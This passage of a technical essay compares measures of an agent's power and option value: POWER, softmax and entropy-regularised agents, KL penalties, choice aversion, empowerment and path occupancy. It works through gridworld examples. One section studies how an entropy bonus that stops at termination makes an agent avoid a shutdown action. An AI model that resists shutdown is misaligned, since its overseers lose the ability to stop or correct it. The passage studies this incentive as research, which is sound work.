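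Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, computed POWER in gridworld mazes for optimal agents with rewards drawn uniformly and independently for each cell. For a short-sighted agent, all the junctions in a maze had roughly the same POWER, corridor cells had less, and dead ends had the least. As γ rose from 0.01 to 0.99, POWER became concentrated in a few central cells. For example, two junctions had the same number of exits, but one was at least ten steps from the far corner of the maze, while the other was within seven steps of every cell. The extra distance hardly matters to an agent that considers only the next step. Harris found the same pattern on an irregular grid with 220 cells.

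Harris also states that POWER always rises with the planning horizon. This holds in these mazes because the agent can stay in any cell. It moves on only if what follows is at least as good, so putting more weight on later rewards can't reduce its normalised value. POWER can fall if the agent doesn't have the option to stay. The lobby's POWER falls from 3/4 to 1/2 as γ rises, and POWER also falls in Turner and colleagues' example of a neighbouring state that sends the agent straight back.

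### POWER for an agent that makes mistakes

All these figures assume that the agent acts optimally once it has a goal. Turner and colleagues object to this in an appendix: some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a person therefore has the power to win the lottery. They replace the optimal policy with a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount factor and returns the policy the agent would actually follow. For γ below 1, suboptimal POWER is

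$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\gamma)\,V_R^{\text{pol}}(s',\gamma)\big],$$

where the average covers the reward function R and the next state s′, which the agent reaches by following its policy. The value at γ = 1 is the limit. If pol returns optimal policies, the formula gives ordinary POWER.

The example has 10^(10^10) actions, half leading left and half right. The left actions are split evenly between two final states. On the right, one action leads to one final state, another leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. An agent that explores at random will practically never find the two special actions. With γ = 1 and uniform rewards, its suboptimal POWER at the start is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it can navigate to the three final states that are easy to find, and 5/6 if it learns about all five. Until it finds the special actions, it has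 more suboptimal POWER on the left (2/3) than on the right (1/2), whereas an optimal agent has more POWER on the right (3/4).

Even if it knew the environment, an agent that applies softmax to each action would almost always take one of the ordinary actions on the right, because they so heavily outnumber a special one. The exception would be if the special action's advantage divided by τ were about 23 billion. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a temperature of 1, that would require γ to be within about one part in 23 billion of 1.

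For softmax agents in smaller environments, temperature and discounting jointly determine how much POWER a choice provides. At a junction with two final states and uniform rewards, the agent picks the better state with log-odds of γ/((1 − γ)τ) times the difference in reward. Averaging over rewards gives these values of suboptimal POWER:

| γ | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.654 | 0.540 | 0.504 |
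| 0.9 | 0.666 | 0.651 | 0.537 |
| 0.99 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.654 |

At γ = 0.5 and τ = 10, the agent has hardly more power at the junction than at a dead end, where any agent's power is 1/2. It has two options at the junction but chooses between them almost at random.

Adding options raises a softmax agent's POWER less than an optimal agent's. As the number of final states grows, the optimal agent's POWER approaches 1, while at τ = 1 the softmax agent's approaches only 0.582 for γ = 0.5 and 0.889 for γ = 0.9. This is because the softmax agent sometimes chooses mediocre options, and the growing number of these offsets the greater chance that one option is excellent.

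Noise can also change how places rank by POWER. At γ = 0.2, the lobby has more ordinary POWER than the junction (0.70 against 0.67), but at τ = 1 its suboptimal POWER is slightly lower (0.509 against 0.510). The rooms off the lobby offer one-off rewards, and a softmax agent is worse at picking the best of those than at picking the best lasting reward.

### Single and recurring choices under an entropy bonus

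For an entropy-regularised agent, choices have value even without reward. Suppose left leads to a final state and right leads to a single choice among n distinct final states, that none of these states gives a reward, and that the agent collects no entropy in final states. The choice on the right is then worth τ log n when the agent reaches it, and γτ log n from the start. Dividing by τ gives log-odds of γ log n, so the odds of going right are n^γ to 1.

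A higher τ makes the bonus larger but also makes the current choice noisier. These effects cancel exactly, so the chance of going right does not depend on temperature. For n = 2, that chance is 0.500 at γ = 0, 0.586 at γ = 0.5, 0.651 at γ = 0.9 and 0.667 at γ = 1. The 2/3 for very high temperatures in the original fork is the undiscounted case, γ = 1.

If the choice lies k steps ahead, the odds become n^(γ^k) to 1, which moves closer to even as k grows. Massiani and colleagues observe that the entropy bonus keeps the agent's most likely path away from dangerous states. This effect is stronger at higher temperatures, but it similarly fades when the dangerous states are more steps away.

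A recurring choice behaves differently. Suppose right now leads to an open region where the agent has four free moves at every step, for ever, and no reward. Left leads to a dead end that pays 1 per step. The region is worth τ log 4 per step and the dead end 1 per step, so the log-odds of going right are

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\tau\log 4-1}{\tau}.$$

The agent favours the region only if τ exceeds 1/log 4, or about 0.72, whatever its discount factor. A higher discount factor strengthens the agent's preference for or against the region. At τ = 1, the probability of going right is 0.595 for γ = 0.5 and 0.970 for γ = 0.9. At τ = 0.5, it is 0.351 for γ = 0.5 and 0.004 for γ = 0.9. When the discount factor is high, a modest change in temperature near the threshold can therefore move the agent from almost always going right to almost never doing so, or the reverse.

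Raising the temperature further doesn't make the agent indifferent again. As τ grows without limit, the odds approach 4^(γ/(1 − γ)) to 1, which is 4 to 1 at γ = 0.5 and 262,144 to 1 at γ = 0.9. Under softmax over optimal values, a high enough temperature always brings the odds for this choice close to even. An entropy-regularised agent with a high temperature and a high discount factor acts randomly from step to step, but very reliably moves to states where it can keep acting randomly.

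Patience also changes which options such an agent prefers. Suppose going left offers a single choice among 100 final states, and going right leads to two rooms between which the agent can move freely forever, again with no rewards. The choice on the left is worth 4.61τ and the rooms are worth 0.69τ/(1 − γ), so the agent favours the rooms once γ exceeds about 0.85. It goes to the rooms 17% of the time at γ = 0.5 and 89% at γ = 0.9. POWER with uniform rewards is higher for the 100 final states at every γ, at 0.99 compared with 0.67 for the rooms. A patient agent with an entropy bonus can therefore prefer endless small choices to one large choice that would serve far more goals.

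### The limit of full patience

As γ approaches 1, a discounted sum of rewards and bonuses usually grows without limit. Multiplying it by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average over time, with the weight spread over more and more steps. In the limit, the early steps no longer matter, and the agent maximises its average reward per step plus τ times its entropy rate, which is the long-run average entropy of its choices. When it must choose between separate regions, it picks the one where this total is higher. It therefore always chooses the four free moves when τ is above 0.72 and the dead end when τ is below it.

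Within a region, the soft Bellman equation becomes an eigenvector problem. Write ρ for the highest achievable total per step, and h(s) for the advantage of starting in state s. Suppose every state in the region can reach every other, and each action leads with certainty to a different next state. Then

$$h(s)+\rho = R(s)+\tau\log\sum_{s'}\exp\big(h(s')/\tau\big),$$

where the sum runs over the states that the agent can reach in one step. Dividing by τ and exponentiating, with ψ(s) = exp(h(s)/τ) and λ = exp(ρ/τ), gives

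$$\lambda\,\psi(s) = \exp\big(R(s)/\tau\big)\sum_{s'}\psi(s').$$

This equation is linear in ψ. Up to scaling, only one solution is positive in every state, and it corresponds to the largest eigenvalue λ. The agent moves from s to each possible next state with probability proportional to the value of ψ there.

Without rewards, τ disappears from the equation and the agent performs what physicists call a maximal-entropy random walk. Unlike an ordinary random walk, which picks each next step with equal probability, this walk makes long paths equally likely if they have the same length and endpoints, so it favours steps with more possible continuations.

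For example, suppose that from room A the agent can stay in A or go to B, and that from B it can only return to A. There are 13 different five-step routes from A, and 8 of them (61.5%) begin by staying there. As the routes get longer, this share approaches 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, which is the agent's chance of staying in A at γ = 1. For less patient agents, the chance is 0.500 at γ = 0, 0.570 at γ = 0.5 and 0.610 at γ = 0.9. Staying more often lowers the agent's entropy at the current step, but the agent then spends less time in B, where it has no choice. Its entropy rate rises from 0.462 nats per step when it chooses between staying and leaving with equal probability to 0.481 at γ = 1.

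In larger environments, this leaning can have much greater effects. Zdzisław Burda and colleagues, the physicists who described the walk in 2009, studied it on grids with a few randomly missing links. An ordinary random walk spreads over such a grid, but they found that the maximal-entropy walk concentrates in the largest roughly round area with no missing links. It stays in open areas because it can keep varying its path there. POWER is similarly concentrated in Harris's mazes, but the reason is that central cells are close to many possible goals.

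### The limit of zero temperature

At the other extreme, as τ approaches 0, a softmax agent in a finite environment becomes optimal. But several actions may be tied for best, so optimality does not always determine what the agent does. Jhaveri and colleagues examine which optimal policy a regularised agent ends up with. Their agent incurs a penalty of τ times its policy's KL divergence from a reference policy, a version of the entropy bonus discussed earlier.

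In a finite environment, the agent's behaviour provably converges to a single policy as temperature falls to zero, provided that some optimal policy has a finite penalty (its total discounted divergence from the reference policy). The limit is the optimal policy with the smallest penalty. If the reference policy is uniform, the agent therefore breaks ties in favour of states where it will have more optimal actions to choose from later. The preference for options remains at zero temperature, but only where it doesn't reduce reward.

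Discounting determines how strong this preference is. Suppose every state has two actions, and the two available now are tied. If the agent takes the first, both actions are optimal at every later step, but if it takes the second, only one is. The penalty per later step is then zero after the first action and log 2 after the second, so the limiting odds are 2^(γ/(1 − γ)) to 1 in favour of the first. That is 2 to 1 at γ = 0.5 and 512 to 1 at γ = 0.9.

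Jhaveri and colleagues also propose a way to remove this preference, called the temperature decoupling gambit. The agent computes its values at a much lower temperature than the one at which it acts, such as τ² for values and τ for actions. Near zero temperature, the soft values of two tied actions differ by an amount proportional to the temperature used to compute them. If the agent acts at the same temperature, the temperature cancels and a fixed preference remains. If it acts at a much higher temperature, the preference approaches zero as both temperatures do. Jhaveri and colleagues prove that the agent's policy then approaches the reference policy restricted to optimal actions, so the agent chooses uniformly among ties if the reference is uniform.

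In a simulation with three states, two actions and γ = 0.9, the two methods gave different policies in one state. The ordinary regularised agent ended up always taking the same action there, while the decoupled agent continued to take both actions equally often. These were estimates from a learning algorithm rather than exact solutions, but the decoupled result agrees with the theorem.

When there are infinitely many actions, an agent's value may not approach the optimum as the temperature falls to zero. Jhaveri and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of 1 only for picking exactly 1/2. With a uniform reference policy, the agent has zero probability of picking 1/2 at any positive temperature, so its value stays at 0, although the optimal value is 1.

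Exact ties are unlikely if each state's reward is drawn independently from a continuous distribution, as in most POWER calculations. They are common when the agent earns a reward only for reaching a goal, because routes of the same length are then equally good. Suppose one such route starts with a move left and three start with the same move right, then split at the next step. With a uniform reference policy and γ = 0.9, the regularised agent goes right 73% of the time as τ approaches 0, while the decoupled agent goes right half the time.

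## What the entropy bonus counts as an option

In most of the calculations so far, the entropy-regularised agent had no further choices once it reached a final state, and each of its actions led somewhere different. The formal definition that Turner and colleagues use instead gives the agent the same list of actions in every state, including final states, and allows several actions to have the same effect. An entropy bonus rewards the agent for varying its actions whether or not they lead to different places. The bonus therefore depends on the number of action labels, and it can be as large in a dead end as in an open region, or larger.

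### Final states with a full set of actions

Suppose every state has n actions and there are no rewards. If every state has the same soft value V, the soft Bellman equation reads

$$V = \tau\log\big(n\exp(\gamma V/\tau)\big) = \tau\log n+\gamma V, \quad\text{so}\quad V=\frac{\tau\log n}{1-\gamma}.$$

The equation has only one solution, so this is the soft value of every state, including a final state where all n actions lead back to it. The agent can keep varying its actions there forever and collect the same τ log n per step as it would in an open region.

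Turner and colleagues define a final state this way, and note that environments often represent shutdown as one. Without rewards, an entropy-regularised agent is indifferent to that kind of shutdown. If it has four actions and one triggers shutdown, it takes that action 25% of the time, at any temperature and any discount factor. Survival still has higher POWER, because POWER depends on which states the agent can visit and when. Turner and colleagues call two actions equivalent if they have the same transition probabilities, so adding an equivalent action to a state doesn't change which states the agent can visit or when.

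Rewards bring back some preference for the open branch, but a weaker one than before. Suppose every state has two actions in the undiscounted fork with utilities of 5 on the left and 10 and 0 on the right. Of the four possible two-step action sequences, two end in A, one in B and one in C, so the agent's softmax includes A twice. This lowers the chance of going right from 69% to 53% at τ = 10, and from 2/3 to 1/2 in the limit of high temperature.

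The agent can now also favour left over the open branch in most orders of the utilities. With utilities of 6, 5 and 0, it does so in four of the six orders once τ exceeds about 1.48. Earlier, only noise-aware softmax failed in this way. The guarantee for the entropy-regularised agent required each action to lead to a distinct outcome, and the spare action at A breaks that condition.

Several changes to the environment or the objective make such an agent prefer open futures again:

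- giving final states fewer actions than other states, as in the original fork;
- stopping the entropy bonus when the episode ends;
- penalising some actions so heavily that the agent hardly uses them, so that states differ in how many usable actions they have;
- measuring entropy over the states the agent reaches instead of the actions it takes.

### When the bonus stops at termination

Reinforcement-learning programs usually divide experience into episodes and add nothing to the total after an episode ends. For ordinary rewards, this is the same as moving the agent to a final state with zero reward. Massiani and colleagues note that this isn't true for entropy, because entropy can keep adding up in a final state that gives no reward. If the agent can no longer collect entropy after a failure, the loss acts as a further penalty for failing.

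This penalty can be large. With four harmless actions and τ = 0.1, the agent can collect an entropy bonus of up to 0.1 × log 4 = 0.139 per step. At γ = 0.99 the discounted total is 13.9, so staying alive can be worth 13.9 units of reward in an environment that has no reward. The total is 1.39 at γ = 0.9 and 139 at γ = 0.999.

Suppose again that one of the four actions shuts the agent down, but that the bonus now stops at shutdown. The chance of choosing that action falls from 25% to 9.2% at γ = 0.5, and to about one in 59,000 at γ = 0.9. Temperature does not affect these figures because there are no rewards to compare with the bonus. Whether the bonus stops at shutdown would not change an optimal agent's behaviour, but it determines whether the entropy-regularised agent avoids shutdown at all.

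The same effect can work against the designer's goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the agent has four harmless actions everywhere else. At γ = 0.99 and any temperature above about 0.007, wandering forever is worth more than finishing.

Penalties on actions work differently, because they can favour some living states over others. In Massiani and colleagues' setting, the agent has the same actions in every state, but some lead to failure. As the penalty for failure grows, the agent uses those actions less and less, until the number of safe actions in a state limits its bonus there. At τ = 0.1, the bonus per step is then 0.139 higher on open ground with four safe actions than on a ledge with only one. Massiani and colleagues prove that no finite penalty exactly reproduces an agent that is forbidden to fail, but that above a finite threshold the two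 agents' most likely actions are the same. The bonus still depends on how actions are labelled, so four safe actions that leave a robot standing where it is add as much entropy as four safe directions to walk in.

### An entropy bonus pays for steps and a KL penalty does not

Since KL divergence from the uniform policy is log n minus entropy, an entropy bonus and a KL penalty differ by a constant τ log n per step. The bonus adds between 0 and τ log n to the agent's total at each step, while the penalty subtracts between 0 and τ log n. This constant doesn't affect behaviour if the agent cannot change how many steps it gets. But if its actions can end the episode, the bonus gives it more incentive to keep the episode going than the penalty does.

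In the shutdown example, a KL-penalised agent with a uniform reference policy shuts down 25% of the time at every discount factor, even though nothing is added after the episode ends. The agent incurs no penalty for acting uniformly, and it gains nothing by surviving. If it can earn rewards later, it may well prefer to survive, but only because of those rewards.

*Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) compares the entropy bonus with the KL penalty on Atari games, using a DQN implementation with one line changed to replace the maximum over actions with a log-sum. At τ = 0.1, the entropy bonus seemed to do slightly better than standard DQN, and the KL penalty did worse. The paper explains that adding a positive constant to the reward encourages longer episodes, so the benefit of the entropy bonus may have come from the constant it adds. In a game with 18 actions,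 that constant would be 0.1 × log 18, or 0.29 per step. The comparison covers a handful of games and the explanation is tentative, but it is consistent with the size of the constant, so a high score with an entropy bonus is weak evidence that the agent values options. Developers of language models mostly use a KL penalty, with an earlier version of the model as the reference policy.

### Continuous actions can make survival costly

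For a choice among discrete actions, entropy is never negative. When actions are continuous, such as the torque on a robot's joint, researchers use differential entropy, −∫ p log p, which can be negative. For example, a uniform choice over an interval of width w has differential entropy log w, which is negative when w is less than 1.

Soft actor-critic normally operates at negative entropy. It squashes each component of an action into the interval from −1 to 1 (*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023), where entropy is at most log 2, or 0.69, per dimension. The automatic temperature adjustment from *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) usually targets an entropy of minus the number of action dimensions. An entropy of −1 per dimension corresponds to a uniform choice over an interval 0.37 wide, about 18% of the available range. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)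 describes the temperature as the multiplier on a constraint that keeps average entropy at or above this target.

An agent that meets this target has a negative entropy bonus. With six action dimensions, τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bonus is −0.6 per step and −60 in total. If the entropy sum stops when the robot falls over, the agent avoids that loss of 60 by falling, whereas the agent with four separate actions lost 13.9 by stopping. The agent can also avoid the penalty by acting more randomly, and without any rewards it would do so and receive a positive bonus of up to 42. The entropy term therefore penalizes survival only where the task makes precise control worthwhile.

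The sign of the bonus also depends on the units of the actions. Suppose an engineer rescales the six action components to run from −10 to 10, without changing the robot or how it moves. Each dimension's entropy rises by log 10, or 2.30, and the same behaviour earns a total of +78 instead of −60. If each component ran from −0.5 to 0.5, the highest possible entropy would be 0, and the bonus would equal a KL penalty from the uniform policy. KL divergence does not change when the actions are rescaled, so it is the safer choice when the agent can control an episode's length.

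Zhan and colleagues criticise the usual target for a different reason: it sets the same degree of randomness in every situation. They propose a target for the total discounted entropy over a whole trajectory, equal to the usual target times a factor ρ, divided by 1 − γ. For six action dimensions at γ = 0.99 and ρ = 1, that is −600. The agent can then be precise where mistakes do more harm and more random elsewhere. For two simulated walking robots that fall over easily, they set ρ to 20, which makes the target behaviour much more deterministic. Their agent still maximises reward plus temperature-weighted entropy, so a negative entropy total reduces the value of surviving.

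### Duplicated actions

The seats on the direct train were duplicated actions, which differ in name but not in effect. The table shows how the chance of going right in the original fork changes as the number of actions leading from the start to A increases. Here τ = 10, the utilities are 5 on the left and 10 and 0 on the right, and the final states again have no further choices.

| Actions leading to A | Softmax over outcomes | Softmax over optimal values | Noise-aware softmax | Entropy-regularised agent |
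|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.622 | 0.558 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.452 | 0.387 | 0.530 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.184 |

Having ten copies of "left" does not affect softmax over outcomes, because there are still three outcomes. The other three agents choose among action labels, so they mostly go left.

Duplicate actions also make the entropy-regularised agent more likely to head for the states that contain them. Suppose left leads to a dead end with five buttons that do nothing, and right leads to an open region where the agent always has four moves to different places. There are no rewards. The log-odds of going left are γ/(1 − γ) × log(5/4) at any temperature. The agent prefers the dead end by 1.25 to 1 at γ = 0.5, by 7.4 to 1 at γ = 0.9 and by about 4 billion to 1 at γ = 0.99. Under softmax over optimal values, both branches have value zero and the agent is indifferent.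 The patience that made the entropy-regularised agent reliably choose open regions earlier therefore also makes it reliably choose a dead end that has more action labels.

The problem also arises in learning. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) uses a grid of four rooms in which the agent starts in the bottom right corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top left. Its actions are up, down, left and n copies of "right". With 35 copies, an agent choosing uniformly would move right, away from the goal, 92% of the time. As n grew, soft actor-critic stayed near its starting point and failed to reach the goal.

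### Choice aversion

Economists met the related problem of an agent that values long lists for their own sake. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, add one parameter, κ, to the standard model of repeated softmax choice. With the temperature written out, a menu of n actions is worth

$$\tau\log\sum_i\exp(Q_i/\tau)-\kappa\,\tau\log n.$$

At κ = 0 this is the ordinary soft value. At κ = 1 the log of a sum becomes the log of an average, as with a KL penalty from the uniform policy. In general, the agent's bonus is 1 − κ times its entropy, minus κ times its KL divergence from uniform. Agents with different values of κ make the same choices in a single decision. They differ only when choosing between menus, so an observer needs at least two periods to estimate κ.

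One of their examples has the same shape as the fork. A school leaver can start work, which leads to one job later, or go to college, which leads to a choice of two. If all the jobs are equally good, and work and college are equally good in the first period, the odds of going to college are 2^(γ(1 − κ)) to 1. At γ = 0.9, the chance is 65% for κ = 0, 50% for κ = 1 and 35% for κ = 2. When κ is above 1, the later choice makes college less likely than work.

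For values between 0 and 1, the agent wants extra options only if they are good enough. Fudenberg and Strzalecki show that it prefers to add an item to a menu of n items exactly when it would then choose that item with probability above

$$1-\Big(\frac{n}{n+1}\Big)^{\kappa}.$$

In the fork at τ = 10, the agent picks the worthless state C 27% of the time at the junction, so an agent with κ above 0.45 would prefer a junction without C. The same calculation applies to a choice between subscribing to a magazine and deciding on each issue separately. If κ is above 0.51, a reader who would skip 30% of issues is more likely than not to subscribe, and so to give up the later choices.

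The parameter κ also affects when the agent prefers to choose. Suppose the agent will receive one of two equally good items in ten steps, and it can pick the item either at the next step or at the last moment. With the ordinary entropy bonus (κ = 0), it prefers to pick early, because the bonus for choosing is τ log 2 in either case and is discounted less if the choice comes sooner. At γ = 0.9, the agent arranges to decide early 59% of the time, although deciding late would keep both items available for nine more steps. Fudenberg and Strzalecki prove that an agent with κ = 0 prefers the early choice for any menu. An agent with κ ≥ 1 prefers the late choice, unless κ = 1 and it would pick all the items with equal probability, in which case it is indifferent. The agent therefore earns the ordinary bonus when it makes a choice, and earns nothing for keeping the choice open until then.

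Fudenberg and Strzalecki acknowledge that many economists find it natural to like both larger menus and later choices, but in their model a stronger taste for larger menus goes with a stronger taste for choosing early. They say they would sometimes prefer a menu with one great option to one that also contains several awful ones, because choosing takes effort and people make mistakes. This is a reason to use a positive κ to describe people, but it does not settle which value suits an artificial agent.

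Choice aversion also only partly solves the problem of duplicates. At κ = 1, copying every item in a menu the same number of times leaves the menu's value unchanged, and a final state where every action loops is worth no more than one with a single action. But copying only the worthless state C at the junction lowers the junction's value from 6.20 to 4.53, because C now counts twice in the average. And because κ does not affect choices within a menu, giving the agent ten copies of "left" at the start still makes it more likely to go left.

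A non-uniform reference policy can correct both faults. If it divides the probability of a single "left" among the ten copies, the KL-penalised agent behaves as it would with no copies. But the designer has to know which actions are duplicates and decide how much weight to give each branch, since the agent's preference between the branches depends on that weight.

### Merging actions that lead to the same state

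An agent could instead learn which actions are duplicates. Baram and colleagues replace the entropy of the agent's actions with the entropy of its next state. When outcomes are certain, the bonus for an action becomes −log of the total probability of all actions that lead to the same next state, so those actions count as one. Suppose two of three actions lead to one state and the third leads to another. Action entropy is highest when the agent takes each action a third of the time, which leads it to the first state two thirds of the time, whereas next-state entropy is highest when it reaches each state half the time.

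The agent now gets no bonus in a final state where every action loops, because the next state is always the same. In the fork with two actions in every state and no rewards, the odds of going right were even, but they now return to 2^γ to 1, the same as when final states have no choices. The agent also no longer has a reason to prefer the five dead buttons.

Baram and colleagues find duplicates by training a network to predict which action took the agent from one state to the next. Actions that the network cannot tell apart count as redundant. In the four-room test, their version of soft actor-critic reached the goal and the ordinary version failed. In several Atari games, they made every sequence of two moves a single action, which creates many duplicates. Plain DQN often gained nothing from the extra actions, while a version that merged redundant actions did better, in some games by a wide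 margin. On simulated robots, merging helped when rewards were rare and made little difference when they were frequent. These tests measure how well agents learn a task, so they support the claim that duplicates hinder exploration, but they do not test whether a trained agent prefers states that keep more options open.

Merging actions by next state also makes the count of options depend on how states are labeled instead of how actions are labeled. If two buttons lead to states that differ only in which indicator light is on, next-state entropy counts the buttons as different options. So does POWER with independent rewards, which would rise from 1/2 to 2/3 if A were split into two such final states. This is a mistake unless some plausible goal depends on which light is on.

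A bonus for next-state entropy, like one for the entropy of whole paths, rewards the agent for seeking out coin tosses. Baram and colleagues split this entropy into a part that comes from the environment and a part that comes from differences between the effects of the agent's actions. They consider the first part undesirable when the aim is control, and concentrate on the second, which measures how much, on average, can be inferred about the agent's action from the next state. Neither a coin toss that the agent cannot influence nor a button that does nothing adds to this quantity.

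## Empowerment and path occupancy compared with POWER

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is the highest mutual information that an agent could create between its next n actions and the state it then reaches. Mutual information is how much, on average, knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Like POWER, empowerment is a property of a state and does not depend on what a particular agent wants. Under the newer maximum occupancy principle, the agent's only goal is variety in its future actions and states. Researchers present both ideas as ways of keeping options open, but the two differ in what counts as an option and in how they treat time.

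### Empowerment as the capacity of a channel

A communication channel turns an input, such as a keystroke, into an output, such as a letter on a distant screen, perhaps with errors. The capacity of the channel is the most information that a sender can get through it by choosing inputs well. For empowerment, the environment is the channel, the agent's action sequence is the input and the state after n steps is the output:

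$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)}\big[H(s_n)-H(s_n\mid a_1,\dots,a_n)\big].$$

The first term is the entropy of the state reached, and the second is the entropy that remains once the actions are known. In a deterministic environment the actions fix the state, so the second term is zero. The first is largest when the agent makes every reachable state equally likely. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of states reachable in n steps, as *Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) points out. Base-2 logarithms give empowerment in bits, and one bit is 0.693 nats, the unit for the natural logarithms used so far.

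In the fork, the agent can be at A or at the junction after one step, so the start has an empowerment of 1 bit at n = 1. After two or more steps the agent can be at A, B or C, so the start's empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Going left leads to a state with 0 bits at every n and going right leads to one with 1 bit, so an agent that moves to the more empowered state goes right.

Duplicating an action does not change empowerment. Ten copies of "left" still lead to one state, and a dead end with five useless buttons has an empowerment of zero. Empowerment does depend on which states count as distinct, so a button that switches an indicator light adds one bit. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a version in which the designer chooses a sensor that picks out the relevant parts of the state. With a sensor that ignores the light, the extra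 bit disappears.

Empowerment penalises unreliable control more heavily than POWER does. Suppose a junction has three final states, but the agent reaches the one it aims for only 80% of the time and otherwise lands in one of the other two at random. Compared with a reliable junction with two final states, its empowerment is much lower (0.66 bits against 1 bit), but its POWER under independent uniform rewards is slightly higher (0.675 against 0.667). Errors greatly reduce how much information the agent's actions carry about the final state, but they reduce its reward, averaged over goals, only a little, because it still gets its first choice most of the time.

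Neither measure accounts for the agent's own noise. Empowerment, as a channel capacity, allows for every possible action sequence, however unlikely the agent is to find it. The blog post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* gives the example of strings of bits that would give anyone who typed them billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. By this measure, the money is already within reach. Turner and colleagues illustrate the same fault with the winning lottery ticket. A softmax agent has the same empowerment at τ = 100 as at τ = 0.1, although its suboptimal POWER is lower at τ = 100.

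### A fixed horizon in place of a discount factor

The horizon n is a sharp cutoff, whereas a discount factor reduces the weight of later steps gradually. A state that takes n steps to reach counts in full, but one that takes n + 1 steps does not count at all. States the agent passes through before step n do not count either, while discounting gives the earliest steps the most weight.

The lobby that opens onto three rooms, all leading to the same final state, has an empowerment of 1.58 bits at n = 1 and zero from n = 2 onwards. A junction with two final states has 1 bit at every n. Their ranking therefore reverses between n = 1 and n = 2, much as their POWER ranking reverses at γ = 1/3. Long horizons also take a lot of computation, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with n, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes. With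 nine actions and five steps, there are 59,049 sequences.

Turner and colleagues object in an appendix that the choice of n is arbitrary and unrelated to the agent's discount factor. They also describe two kinds of case in which they think empowerment gives the wrong answer.

The n-step empowerment of a state can depend on whether n is odd or even, in which case it has no limit as n grows. This happens at a hub with two side rooms if the agent must move at every step and each room leads only back to the hub. Starting from the hub, the agent can be in either room after an odd number of steps, which gives 1 bit of empowerment, but only at the hub after an even number, which gives zero. The hub's POWER doesn't have this problem, because it varies continuously with γ.

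The other case concerns control over the states an agent passes through. Suppose an agent passes through one of two rooms and then settles in one of two final states. In the first layout, each room leads to its own final state. In the second, each room leads to both. Empowerment is 1 bit at every n in both layouts, since the agent can always reach exactly two states in n steps. But the second layout always lets the agent combine the better room with the better final state, while the first allows this only if that room leads to that final state. With uniform rewards and γ = 1/2, the starting state's POWER is 0.617 in the first layout and 0.667 in the second.

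As a possible fix, Turner and colleagues suggest using the capacity between the agent's actions and the whole state trajectories produced by stationary policies, which follow the same rule whenever the agent is in the same state. The first layout then has two trajectories and the second has four, so their scores are 1 bit and 2 bits. They still consider POWER better suited to decision processes, because its definition uses optimal value.

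*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines a trajectory version of empowerment without the restriction to stationary policies, so each action may depend on everything that has happened so far. In the earlier choice between 100 final states and two rooms that the agent can move between forever, ordinary empowerment favours the final states by 6.64 bits to 1, in agreement with POWER. The repair that Turner and colleagues propose still favours the final states, because a deterministic stationary policy can produce only three trajectories in the rooms: stay, move once and stay, or alternate. With history-dependent choices, n steps in the rooms allow 2ⁿ trajectories, which exceeds 100 from n = 7 onwards. This version therefore comes to favour endless small choices, as a patient agent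 with an entropy bonus does.

### Options that serve no goal

Trajectories can also differ in ways that matter to nobody. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine a robot that decides which of two interfaces a person gets for three steps. One is a board of seven switches, and the person can flip one or none at each step. That allows 8³ = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits, but the person cannot reach any of their four possible goals. The other interface lets the person go to any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or to none, which allows 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment chooses the switches.

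POWER avoids this mistake only if its reward distribution reflects the person's possible goals. If the game continued forever and every pattern of switches had an independent uniform reward, a far-sighted agent's POWER would be higher with the switches (128/129) than with the goals (5/6).

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, to see how often the two kinds of measure agree in less contrived settings. Each state had eight actions, which led to five outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a possible goal. Their measure of goal attainment adds up an agent's chances of reaching each goal when it tries to reach that goal. If the outcomes are final states, this measure ranks the 50 states exactly as POWER does when the reward is 1 at one randomly chosen outcome and 0 at the rest.

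The average Kendall rank correlation between empowerment and a bound that always rises with goal attainment was 0.58, so the two quantities ranked a random pair of states in the same order about 79% of the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that this setting favours agreement because it has no outcomes that are useless to everyone.

### The maximum occupancy principle

Most theories of behaviour assume that agents maximise some kind of reward. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose instead that agents try to occupy as much as possible of the space of future paths, and that food and safety matter because they allow an agent to keep moving. Their agent maximises the expected value of

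$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big[\alpha\,H(A\mid s_t)+\beta\,H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The first entropy is that of the agent's choice, and the second is that of the environment's response to the chosen action. They derive this form from three requirements. A rare path must add more occupancy than a common one, the gain must vary smoothly with the path's probability, and gains along a path must add up. The value of a state then satisfies

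$$V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_{a}\exp\!\Big(\frac{\beta\,H(S'\mid s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]}{\alpha}\Big),$$

where the sum covers only the actions available in s. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the equation has one solution and that repeated updating converges to it.

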